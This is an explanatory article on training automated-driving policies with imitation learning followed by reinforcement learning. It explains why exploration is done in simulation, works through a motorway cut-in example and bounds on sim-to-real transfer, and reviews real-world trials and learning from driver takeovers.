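# Reinforcement learning after pre-training for safer driving policies, and why it is done in simulation

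## How driving policies are trained: imitation first, reinforcement learning afterwards

A driving policy is the trained model in an automated car that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to copy recorded human driving. In post-training, developers change the model further, for example with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, a scoring rule rewards progress and penalises crashes, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy must fail in order to learn this way, so developers mostly run this training in simulation.

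A driving policy is controlling a car in the middle lane of a motorway when a van from the next lane pulls into the gap ahead, 15 metres away and 5 metres per second slower. If neither vehicle brakes, they will collide in three seconds. The policy's training recordings contain many hours of steady lane-keeping but only a few cut-ins, most of them gentler than this one.

### Copying human drivers

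The usual method of pre-training is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Developers pair what the car's sensors registered at a given moment with what the human driver did next. For each pair, the model produces its own answer, and a loss function measures how far it is from the human's. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as minimising (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)) over N pairs, where oᵢ is an observation, yᵢ is the human's action or path, L is the loss, and π_θ is the policy with parameters θ. Some policies output a control action directly. Others output waypoints, which are future positions that a separate controller converts into steering and braking.

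*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces imitation learning to ALVINN, an early neural network for steering a car, and NVIDIA's survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* describes it as still the dominant way to train driving policies. It is attractive because nobody has to write down what good driving is, and the car does not have to try anything out while it learns.

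But the loss is averaged over all recorded moments, and a few cut-ins among millions of ordinary frames barely change it, so a policy that ignores the van altogether can still have a low loss. Collisions are even rarer than cut-ins. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloning discourages them only implicitly, because human drivers seldom have them. Staying close to the human path doesn't guarantee good driving either, since two paths can be equally far from the human's while one is smooth and the other involves hard braking for no reason. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes cloned policies that merely extend the car's past motion into the future, which is nearly always right on an empty motorway but wrong when the van cuts in.

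### Open loop, closed loop and compounding error

Behaviour cloning is open-loop training, meaning that the policy's output does not affect its next input. Suppose the human in the recording braked the moment the van crossed the line, but the policy would have held a steady speed for another half-second. This counts as a small error in training, but the delay has no consequences, because the next input is still the next recorded frame, in which the human has already begun to slow down.

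On the road the policy drives in closed loop, so each action changes the next situation. The same half-second of delay cuts the gap to 12.5 metres without reducing the closing speed. The next camera image shows the van nearer, and approaching faster, than it did in the recordings. No human demonstrated what to do from there. The policy is more likely to make a mistake in such a state, and another mistake leads to a state even less like the training data. Researchers call this mismatch with the training data covariate shift, and they call its growth compounding error. Even without an emergency, a slight drift from the lane centre can build up until the car leaves the road.

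*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the worst case for imitation learning. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can reach T²ε, because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. Without this compounding, the number would be about Tε. For example, at ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving make T = 100. With one error per thousand decisions, the policy could then make 10 mistakes on average, instead of 0.1 without compounding.

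Some constructed problems reach that bound, but it is an upper limit and doesn't predict how a real car will perform. The extra cost depends largely on how recoverable a mistake is. Suppose the expert could take over after any single wrong action and repair it at an extra cost of at most u. If ε now measures the policy's errors in the states it reaches itself, the total extra cost is at most uTε. In the cut-in, u changes by the second, because a good driver can easily repair a late reaction at 12.5 metres but can do very little at two metres.

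Later work shows that cloning error can grow more slowly than the square of T, or much faster, depending on the conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that it can grow only in proportion to T. This result requires a logarithmic loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, one policy shared across all time steps, and a model class that contains the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in stable, smooth systems, though sufficiently spread-out expert data avoids this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that the guarantees for discrete actions apply poorly to continuous control, because they require the learner to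 match the expert more closely than it can in that setting.

Driving actions can be continuous, like a steering angle, or discrete. Some models choose from a fixed set of actions. Peng and colleagues, who model the traffic around the car, divide acceleration into a 13-by-13 grid. So the theory establishes that errors can compound and that wider data helps, but developers have to measure how fast errors compound in a particular policy. The helpful data is also hard to get, because a recording of a skilled driver rarely shows a recovery from half a second of inattention.

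### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy in closed loop, meaning on the states that the policy's own actions lead to.

The *state* is everything relevant about the scene at one instant, such as the positions and speeds of both vehicles and the lane layout. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the policy, for instance a set of camera images. The *action* is what the policy does at that step, such as braking moderately. The scene then changes, and the *reward* is a number that scores what happened. A *rollout* is one run of the policy through the scene, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the run, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. *Exploration* means trying actions whose consequences the learner does not yet know. The policy assigns probabilities to its possible actions and samples from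 them, so it might brake at once in one rollout, swerve in another, and carry on and hit the van in a third.

A first reward can be very simple. NVIDIA, in its guide to the training framework AlpaGym, adds up four terms: progress with a weight of 1, any collision with −10, leaving the road with −5, and distance from the recorded human path with −0.01. (Stricter designs cut the whole reward when the car breaks a safety constraint.)

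The reward scores what the policy did without giving the correct action, and a policy-gradient update converts these scores into a change of parameters. For each action in the rollout, the algorithm estimates how much better or worse than expected things turned out. This estimate is called the *advantage*, written Â. The algorithm then shifts the parameters to make better-than-expected actions more probable in that situation and worse ones less probable, with a bigger shift when the difference from expectation is bigger. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the update direction as the average of ∇ log π_θ(a|s) · Â, where the first factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s.

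In the cut-in, the crash comes up to three seconds after the missed chance to brake. The return for each decision includes rewards through the end of the run, so the penalty still counts against that earlier decision. The algorithm also never has to differentiate through the simulator or the reward, so a yes-or-no collision flag is enough.

What remains is the word "expected". The two algorithms that recur in work on driving estimate it differently.

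Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman and colleagues, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. An action has a positive advantage when the return that follows is higher than predicted. PPO also limits each update, because several rounds of optimisation on the same rollouts can otherwise make the policy much worse. With a typical setting, once training has raised the probability of a successful hard-braking action by a fifth, from 5% to 6%, raising it further does not improve the objective until the policy has driven again and produced new data.

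Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function and instead compares each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for language models that solve mathematics problems, and AlpaGym uses it by default. In driving, the task can be one traffic scene. Suppose the policy meets the van four times from the same starting point, and the reward includes only NVIDIA's progress and collision terms, with progress measured as a fraction of the route. Three runs brake in time and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The fourth crashes after 40% of the route and scores 0.4 − 10 = −9.6. The average is −1.8. Subtracting it from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each safe run an advantage of about +0.6 and the crash about −1.7. If all four runs had crashed at the same point, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn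 nothing from them.

### Why training starts from a competent policy

A policy with random parameters would be in roughly that position all the time. It would hit something or leave the road long before it met the van, so its rollouts would contain little behavior worth reinforcing. Gao and colleagues therefore train the policy to imitate human drivers first, to avoid what they call an "unstable cold start", and start reinforcement learning only once it can drive. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call imitation a "policy bootstrapper". They see the value of reinforcement learning in refining a policy, since learning by trial and error often takes millions of interactions. If the policy drives from camera images, training also requires compute to render the images at every one of those steps.

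This is mainly a matter of efficiency. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulators that supply maps and the outlines of other vehicles instead of images can run billions of steps, which makes training from scratch practical.

Pre-training has a second use that plentiful simulation does not replace, which is to teach the policy, from human data, the habits that make driving acceptable to other people. A reward of four terms leaves out most of these habits. For example, a policy that brakes hard at every cut-in would avoid the van and collect nearly the full reward, but it would alarm the driver behind. Developers therefore take some trouble to preserve the habits during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues alternate reinforcement-learning steps with further imitation of human recordings. *CRAFT* (2026) applies a KL penalty, a term in the objective that penalizes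 the policy for departing from a reference version. The reference starts as a copy of the pre-trained policy and then slowly follows the policy as it trains.

Penalizing departures from the pre-trained policy can also preserve that policy's faults. If the pre-trained policy almost never brakes hard for a van, the penalty discourages hard braking. The policy keeps this fault if the penalty's weight is too high, but with too low a weight it may lose its good driving habits on ordinary roads.

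Starting reinforcement learning from a competent policy does not by itself fix the shortage of cut-ins. They would still be rare in rollouts through ordinary traffic, so developers select or build dangerous scenes for this stage. *World Engine* (2026), for example, reconstructs them from recordings.

### Fine-tuning on labels, and filters at run time

Yang and colleagues define post-training as any refinement of the imitation-trained policy with supervision beyond that first stage. This supervision can be rewards, a stronger teacher's answers, or judgements about which of two manoeuvres is preferable.

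Supervised fine-tuning also changes the pre-trained policy, but it uses labels that specify what to do in a situation rather than rewards that score what the policy did. For example, developers could collect several hundred more human cut-ins and continue the cloning on those. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by their learning objective, so fitting action labels is still supervised learning even when the policy itself collected the data.

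Correct labels become hard to find once the policy strays from the human recordings. In the recording, the human braked early and gently, but that braking is no longer enough when the car is 12.5 metres away and still closing at full speed. Da Col and colleagues observe that supervision from human recordings grows more biased the further a policy departs from them. DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, addresses this by asking an expert for the right action in the states the policy has reached, which works only if an expert can label that many states. Reinforcement learning can learn what to do in the late-braking state without an expert, using a scoring rule and a great many attempts, some of which end in a collision with the van.

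A run-time safety filter doesn't change the policy itself. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the common design, in which a monitor computes a safety margin from the current state and, often, the intended action. The filter replaces or modifies the policy's action if the margin falls below a threshold, and otherwise lets it through. In the cut-in, the policy's action is to hold speed, the margin falls too low, and the filter brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that engineers can design such a filter separately from the controller it guards, so they can build the safety mechanism before anyone can verify a complicated learned model.

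The filter doesn't change the policy's probability of braking late, so it has to intervene again at the next cut-in. Yang and colleagues count one similar method as post-training, in which a verifier picks the best of several paths sampled from a fixed policy, but this also leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. Filters can also be used during reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues list filters that override unsafe actions as one way to reduce the risk of exploration while the policy keeps learning.

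## Why not explore on public roads: the argument and its premises

A filter that overrides unsafe actions would make it less dangerous for a policy to practise on public roads, yet developers mostly keep this kind of learning in simulation. *World Engine* presents the reason as a paradox: a policy has to learn its most safety-critical behaviour from the scarcest data, and society cannot afford to collect that data at scale. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

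1. To learn to avoid crashes, a policy needs experience of crashes or near-crashes.
2. Such events are rare in recorded driving.
3. Causing them on public roads endangers people who have not consented to the risk.
4. A simulator can supply them without injuring anyone.
5. What the policy learns in the simulator carries over to the road.

The conclusion is that a policy's failures during training should happen in simulation. The first four premises give developers reasons not to explore on public roads, but practice in simulation makes cars safer only if the last premise is also true.

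### Why learning needs failures, and why they are scarce

Reinforcement learning compares a policy's attempts with one another, so some of them have to go badly. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) similarly argues that crashes alone are not enough as training data, because the learner also needs near-misses in which the car escaped. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly useless, since nothing critical happens until the other vehicle starts its manoeuvre.

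The need for failures comes from this training method, not from driving in general. People typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng note in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), and they don't have to hit anything to learn that they should brake. An engineer can also calculate the necessary braking from the gap and the closing speed, without any crash. Liu and Feng see models that generalise and reason better as one possible way around the shortage of data on dangerous situations.

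Serious crashes are rare. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. EVwire reports that the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026 with 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. This implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes. Waymo gives a rate of 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

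Rare safety-critical events slow learning by more than the time spent waiting for them, because the ordinary samples in between add noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose that a share ρ of the training samples is safety-critical, and that the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average but produce gradients as large as the critical ones do. Liu and Feng prove that a gradient estimate from all the samples then has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical ones. If one sample in a million is critical, the learner needs about a million times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Feng justify the assumption about gradient size by the random starting parameters of a neural network, so the factor could be smaller for a pre-trained policy.

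The premise is weaker for near-misses, which are more common than crashes. *World Engine* finds dangerous scenes by running the pre-trained policy against recorded traffic and keeping the scenes where it collides or leaves the road. The recordings therefore contain dangerous situations, but they don't show the policy's own failures, because a human was driving and handled those situations.

A collection of such scenes also goes out of date. Xu and colleagues observe that a scene loses its training value once the policy has mastered it, while other scenes become more valuable. These more valuable scenes are harder to find on the road, because a safer policy gets into trouble less often.

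### What exploring on the road would cost

*World Engine* refers to ethical, legal and social constraints on collecting dangerous data. It doesn't single out consent, but consent is a natural way to express the objection. Other drivers have not agreed to share the road with a car that is learning, even if its passenger has. Lack of consent can't be the whole objection, because every human learner also imposes some risk on strangers, and most societies accept that. Unlike a human learner, a policy that explores tries actions because their outcomes are uncertain, and it needs a great many attempts.

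Da Col and colleagues supply figures for a rough estimate of the harm. They took a policy that had learned by imitation and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning in a simulator, on recorded scenes of nine seconds each. The policy needed about 6.2 million episodes to come within 5% of the score of their reference policy. If a car had done the same practice on the road:

- 6.2 million episodes of nine seconds would come to 15,500 hours of driving.
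- At an assumed average speed of 30 km/h, the car would cover about 465,000 km.
- At the fine-tuned policy's final rate of one infraction per 3.47 km, it would commit some 134,000 infractions.

An infraction here is an at-fault collision or a departure from the road. A human would have about one crash over the same distance, based on US figures Jacobs cites in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Those figures are one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles when estimated unreported crashes are included.

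The speed is an assumption and does not come from the study. Doubling it would double the distance and the infractions. The infraction rate makes learning on the road look safer than it would be, because Da Col and colleagues measured it after 22 million episodes, long after the 6.2 million counted here. The policy started at one infraction per 0.25 km, and at that rate the total would be about 1.9 million infractions.

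In another respect, the estimate is too high. The simulated traffic repeated its recorded movements whatever the car did, so other vehicles never braked or swerved to avoid it. The study leaves out impacts from behind for this reason, but real drivers would also have prevented many of the frontal and side collisions. A scrape counts the same as a fatal crash in the total. The estimate is also not a forecast for a commercial robotaxi, which would start from a much better policy. But even if other drivers and a person at the wheel prevented 99% of the infractions, more than 1,300 would remain.

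A more efficient method would need less practice. Da Col and colleagues' method required only 6,800 episodes from the policy, but its teacher had already completed 22 million. A closed test track would remove the bystanders and answer the objection about consent, but one car would still have to drive day and night for 21 months, stopping only for repairs, to complete the practice.

### Safety drivers, cautious policies and recorded data

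The calculation assumes that nobody prevents the policy's mistakes. Test cars usually carry a safety driver who can take over, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In May 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride after 16 crashes with its driving system engaged, one of which caused an injury. A person was monitoring the system in every crash, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Only one of the crash reports mentions an attempt to intervene, according to KERA News's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles with a monitor aboard, though Jacobs adds that Tesla's redactions make it hard to tell who was at fault.

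These reports leave out every crash that a monitor prevented, so they can't show how often intervention works. They do show that it sometimes fails in robotaxi fleets. A policy that was trying out uncertain actions would need its monitor far more often than those fleets do.

Safety drivers also limit what the policy can learn. When the van pulls in 15 metres ahead, braking at about 0.8 m/s² is enough if the car starts at once. If the policy holds its speed, the gap shrinks to two metres after 2.6 seconds, and the car must then brake at more than 6 m/s². A safety driver who waits that long lets the policy experience a late reaction, but has almost no time left to correct it. If the driver takes over immediately, everyone stays safe, but the training data doesn't show where the policy's action would have led. Developers can score the takeover itself as a failure, but the policy then learns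 to avoid actions that worry the safety driver, which only partly overlap with actions that lead to crashes.

A second objection is that a pre-trained policy already drives well, so it would explore only small variations on good driving. Some policies are not that good. The one in the calculation began with an infraction every 250 metres. A competent policy, however, has very little to learn from. At the rate implied by Waymo's record, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have a serious-injury crash about once every four months. Near-misses would be more frequent, and learning from those that happen anyway adds no danger, but to get more of them the policy would have to drive worse on purpose.

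Small variations may also fail to find the better behaviour. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that follows the best policy from an imperfect simulator and occasionally takes a random action. The paper constructs cases in which this learner needs on the order of 2^H real episodes to correct the simulator's errors, where H is the number of steps in an episode. As with a combination lock, only one sequence of actions leads to the reward, and random deviations hardly ever produce it. With 30 steps, or three seconds at ten decisions a second, 2^H is about a billion. This is a worst case, and avoiding the van is easier because the car can brake at any of several moments.

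The third alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without exploring, so it avoids the danger of trial and error. But Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, warn that it is not "safe by default". Recordings contain few signals of danger, and the policy may meet situations on the road that they cover poorly. The learner also tends to overestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't support.

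Suppose an offline learner's recordings include no driver who swerved onto the hard shoulder to avoid a van. The learner must estimate the value of that swerve without data. If the estimate is too high, the policy will swerve rather than brake, and no recording will correct the error. A simulator corrects it as soon as the policy tries the swerve and hits the barrier, provided the simulated barrier is in the right place. Offline learning therefore avoids the danger of exploring on public roads, but like simulation, it does not establish how the policy will behave there.

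### How far simulated learning carries over

A simulated crash injures nobody, so the premise that failures in simulation are harmless is the easiest to accept. Making a simulator produce the right failures is harder. Liu and Feng note that many methods for generating dangerous scenes can handle only short segments with few moving objects. They also warn that inaccurate simulated behaviour can mislead developers by making a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

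Practice in simulation also takes computing time. Da Col and colleagues needed 524 seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors to simulate 640 seconds of driving from camera images. At that speed, the 15,500 hours in the calculation would take the machine about 17 months.

The premise that skills carry over has a mathematical counterpart, the simulation lemma. It limits how far a policy's expected return can differ between a simulator and the real world when the simulator is slightly wrong at each step. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version. They compare a real process M with a model M̂ that has the same N states. In the model, every expected reward and every probability of moving from one state to another is within α of its true value. They show that a policy's expected return in M̂ is within ε of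 its return in M if α is no larger than the order of (ε/(N·T·G))². Here T is the number of steps, G is the largest return possible in T steps, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. (With discounted rewards this holds for every policy, as long as T is large enough that later rewards hardly count.)

With N in the denominator, this version is of little use for driving, where the number of possible traffic scenes is practically unlimited. Later versions compare the whole distribution of next states at once. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard bound as

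|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4

V and V̂ are the expected returns of the same policy in the real world and in the simulator. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the expected reward for one step. ε_T is its largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, so a simulator that moves 1% of the probability from one outcome to another has ε_T = 0.02. H is squared for much the same reason that T is squared in the worst case for imitation learning.

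The nine-second episodes from the calculation have 90 steps, so the highest possible return is 90. Suppose the simulator scores rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The bound is then 0.02 × 90 × 89/4, or about 40, so a policy that earns 85 in the simulator is guaranteed only about 45 on the road. If the simulator misplaces 5%, the bound rises to about 200. That is more than twice the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

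Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr point out that the standard derivation keeps adding misplaced probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. Their corrected bound is H − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H), which gives about 30 for an error of 1% and 70 for an error of 5%. They also construct two worlds that differ by exactly this much, so no proof can improve on the bound without further assumptions. A developer who picks the best policy in the simulator could lose up to twice the bound relative to the best policy for the real road, or 61 out of 90 at an error of 1%.

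For safety, the probability of a crash matters more than the average return. A lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the simulator's error in this probability if the state records whether the car has crashed. If the simulator assigns a share ε of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the simulated chance of any event after H steps can differ from the true chance by at most Hε, or by 1 if Hε is larger. With 90 steps and an error of 1%, the real crash probability could be 90 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Reducing that difference to one percentage point would require an error of about 0.01% at every step. Even then, there could be one more crash per hundred episodes than in simulation, or one every 15 minutes of driving.

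These are upper limits, and real policies may transfer much better. The bounds don't account for how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulator always places the van one centimetre from where it would really be, the lemma counts every next state as completely wrong, even though the error would hardly affect a policy.

The errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for models learned from data. Its bound has one term for the model's error and another that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. This is a reason to trust a simulator built from human driving data least in the late-braking states that human drivers rarely reached, which are the states the policy is meant to explore.

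Theory therefore can't settle whether a particular policy will transfer, so developers have to test it. Wagenmaker and colleagues did so with a robot arm that had to push a puck. The policy they trained in simulation failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train a set of policies that try varied ways of moving the puck, and ran these on the real robot to collect data. After learning from that data, the arm succeeded in all six trials.

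This result comes from one small task with a robot arm and may not carry over to cars. The remedy lets the robot explore in the real world, where a badly pushed puck does no harm. A car that needed the same remedy would have to explore in traffic, which the developers had turned to simulation to avoid.

### The risk removed and the risks that remain

In simulation, a policy can commit all 134,000 infractions in the calculation as it learns without harming anyone. Someone still has to drive to record the data, but that involves only the ordinary risks of traffic.

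A policy deployed with errors it learned in the simulator could also cause harm, but that is a separate matter. Suppose the simulated tyres grip better than real ones on a wet road. The policy could learn to brake for the van at the last moment, because late braking always earned full reward in simulation, and then hit a real van in the rain.

When such a policy crashes, it is repeating what worked before, not exploring. It may also give no sign of uncertainty. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* on Avride describes a system that could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The report attributes this to scenario-dependent constraints, but an error learned from a simulator could look the same from outside.

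Deployment also multiplies an error, because every car in a fleet runs the same policy. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. At that rate, a mistake that happens once in ten million miles would occur about every two and a half weeks.

Developers who use simulation also still depend on real incidents to learn what to simulate. Every training scene in *World Engine* comes from a real driving log. The system can turn one recorded cut-in into hundreds of variations, but it varies the traffic, so it won't turn a dry motorway into a flooded one. Engineers can add a flood by hand, but they have to think of it first.

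On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 miles per hour. The Dallas Observer reports that Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, and that it suspended service in six cities in May after videos showed two more of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The San Antonio incident shows a gap in a system's abilities being discovered on a public road, though it is not evidence of how Waymo trains its software.

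Once developers know about a failure, they still have to repair it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass school buses with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had fixed the defect. Waymo says it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

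## What happened when cars learned from real driving

Some researchers have let real cars learn from their own driving, with a person ready to take over. The earliest of these trials posed little danger because the driving task was so limited.

### A car on a 250-metre road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a policy that started with random parameters in control of a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg. The car had one forward-facing camera and a safety driver, and it drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy chose a steering angle and a target speed, and the training algorithm added random noise to both to make the car try different actions. The reward at each step was the forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver intervened, so the return amounted to the distance driven before the intervention.

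The better of two versions compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers before learning from it. After 11 training episodes, it drove the whole road without an intervention. Together, those episodes took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres, less than one length of the road. A version that learned from the raw images trained for 37 minutes and still needed one intervention in its test. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions. Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each version, so a typical run may have been worse.

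The car only had to stay in its lane, and an episode also ended if it exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed, a car travels nearly three metres for each second the driver takes to react, then stops in less than a metre if it brakes at 5 m/s². The policy learned nothing about traffic, and when another driver wanted to use the road, the team could cancel the episode and restore the policy to its earlier state. The team had also tuned the learning algorithm in a simulator before the car moved, so some of the trial and error happened there.

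Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions become rarer as the policy improves, which weakens the training signal. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns more from each intervention. Their method, which they used on a real unmanned ground vehicle, also starts from random parameters. When the supervisor overrides the policy, the algorithm records both actions and trains a value function towards +1 for the supervisor's action and −1 for the policy's. It uses no other reward. At every recorded step, it also pulls the value towards a discounted estimate for the next step, so low values spread back to the moments before a takeover. The policy thus learns what it should have done, but the supervisor's driving becomes the standard of good driving.

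### Acting only where the learned policy is confidently better

A private road offers no practice with traffic. Another way to limit the danger is to leave a conventional driving system in charge and let the learned policy act only where there is evidence that it would drive better. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learned policy intervene only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

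*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps learning from data collected during driving. The team tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. It matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage of training. The team still planned large-scale tests on open roads, according to Tsinghua University.

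In simplified form, such a rule lets the learned policy act in a state s only if

L(s) > V_b(s)

where V_b(s) is the return expected from the baseline policy and L(s) is a cautious lower estimate of the return from the learned one. Suppose the baseline handles 70% of cut-ins without braking hard, and the learned policy has managed 16 out of 20. Its success rate of 80% looks better, but 20 attempts are few, and the 95% lower confidence bound is only about 65%. The baseline therefore stays in control. After 80 successes in 100 attempts the bound is about 73%, and the learned policy may act.

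The rule requires far more evidence for crashes. If the baseline crashes in one cut-in out of a thousand, the learned policy needs about 3,000 cut-ins without a crash before anyone can be 95% confident that it is safer. Until then the baseline keeps control, so the car is no safer than before. The learned policy can't build up that record while the baseline is driving, so developers must either let it act before they are confident in it or estimate its performance from data that another policy collected.

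*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* gives a related rule for replacing an entire policy. In this 2024 paper, a candidate π_can replaces the current policy π_cur only if

ρ₋(D_test, π_can, δ) > ρ(D_test, π_cur)

Here ρ is the performance estimated from the test data D_test, and ρ₋ is the lower confidence bound on that estimate at confidence level δ. This test protects the car only if the test data resemble the traffic it will meet later. The protection also depends on how developers define performance, since an average score can rise while crashes become more frequent. The current policy's score has no margin for error, so if that estimate is too low, a worse policy can replace it. Errors can also add up over many updates. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a slightly worse candidate, 20 independent tests of such candidates have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

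Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use a different switching rule. Their learned correction acts only where the original policy would eventually crash but the car can still return to a state the original policy handles safely. In the cut-in, a car that reacts half a second late is probably still in this region. In simulated urban driving, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48%. The safety guarantee covers only disturbances that leave the car in a recoverable state, and it assumes exact knowledge of which states are recoverable, although in practice neural networks estimate this.

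### TakeVLA: takeovers inside a simulator

A takeover can also serve as training data, because the expert steps in before the accident and the recording shows both the policy's mistake and a better response. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TakeVLA, a training method based on this idea. VLA stands for vision-language-action model, a policy that receives camera images and text instructions, writes a sentence about what to do and why, and then plans a path.

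The takeovers did not happen on a road. The policy drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. The program took over for 2.5 seconds in any of three situations:

- The policy was following another vehicle and failed to slow down within half a second when the expert would have done so.
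- A collision was less than a second away at the current speeds.
- The car was stuck in dense traffic because it had missed its chances to change lane.

In the cut-in, the van is five metres ahead one second before the collision. Braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to avoid it if the car starts immediately, which the program can do. A human supervisor who needed a second to react would be too late.

The first training step is supervised fine-tuning. For the 2.5 seconds after the takeover, the policy learns to copy the expert's actions. For the one second before the takeover, there are no expert actions, so the policy learns only to write a warning, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Because the policy plans its path partly from what it writes, an earlier warning can make it brake earlier. Takeover data make up a fifth of the samples, and the rest come from the original training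 set. Larger shares of takeover data made the policy drive worse.

The policy then goes through reinforcement learning in simplified copies of the takeover scenes. These copies contain positions and outlines but no new camera images. Each copy runs for two seconds, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The policy produces eight responses to each scene, and GRPO compares their rewards. The reward decreases with distance from the expert's path, and any time step with a collision lowers it by 30 points. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its fine-tuned version.

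Gao, Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of this process, each with about 50,000 new samples. They then tested the policy on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark that also runs in CARLA. The benchmark's driving score depends on how much of the route the car completes and on the infractions it commits.

| | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 84.79 | 89.72 |
| Routes completed in time without a violation | 64.84% | 73.73% |
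| Average time to collision | 7.23 s | 8.08 s |

Most of the improvement in the first round came from supervised correction, a fine-tuning step that raised the driving score from 84.79 to 87.25. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.79. With a collision penalty in the reward, reinforcement learning also raised the average time to collision from 7.99 to 8.16 seconds. When the reward counted only distance from the expert's path, the time to collision fell to 7.54 seconds. The benchmark results therefore support learning from takeovers in general more than they support the reinforcement-learning step.

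### Takeovers by real drivers

Real drivers are less consistent than PDM-Lite. They often react late, and sometimes they take over when nothing is wrong.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Nanyang Technological University and the Chinese carmaker Changan used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers supervised the cars, which recorded the 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after each takeover, about 186 hours in all. About 36% of the raw takeovers involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance.

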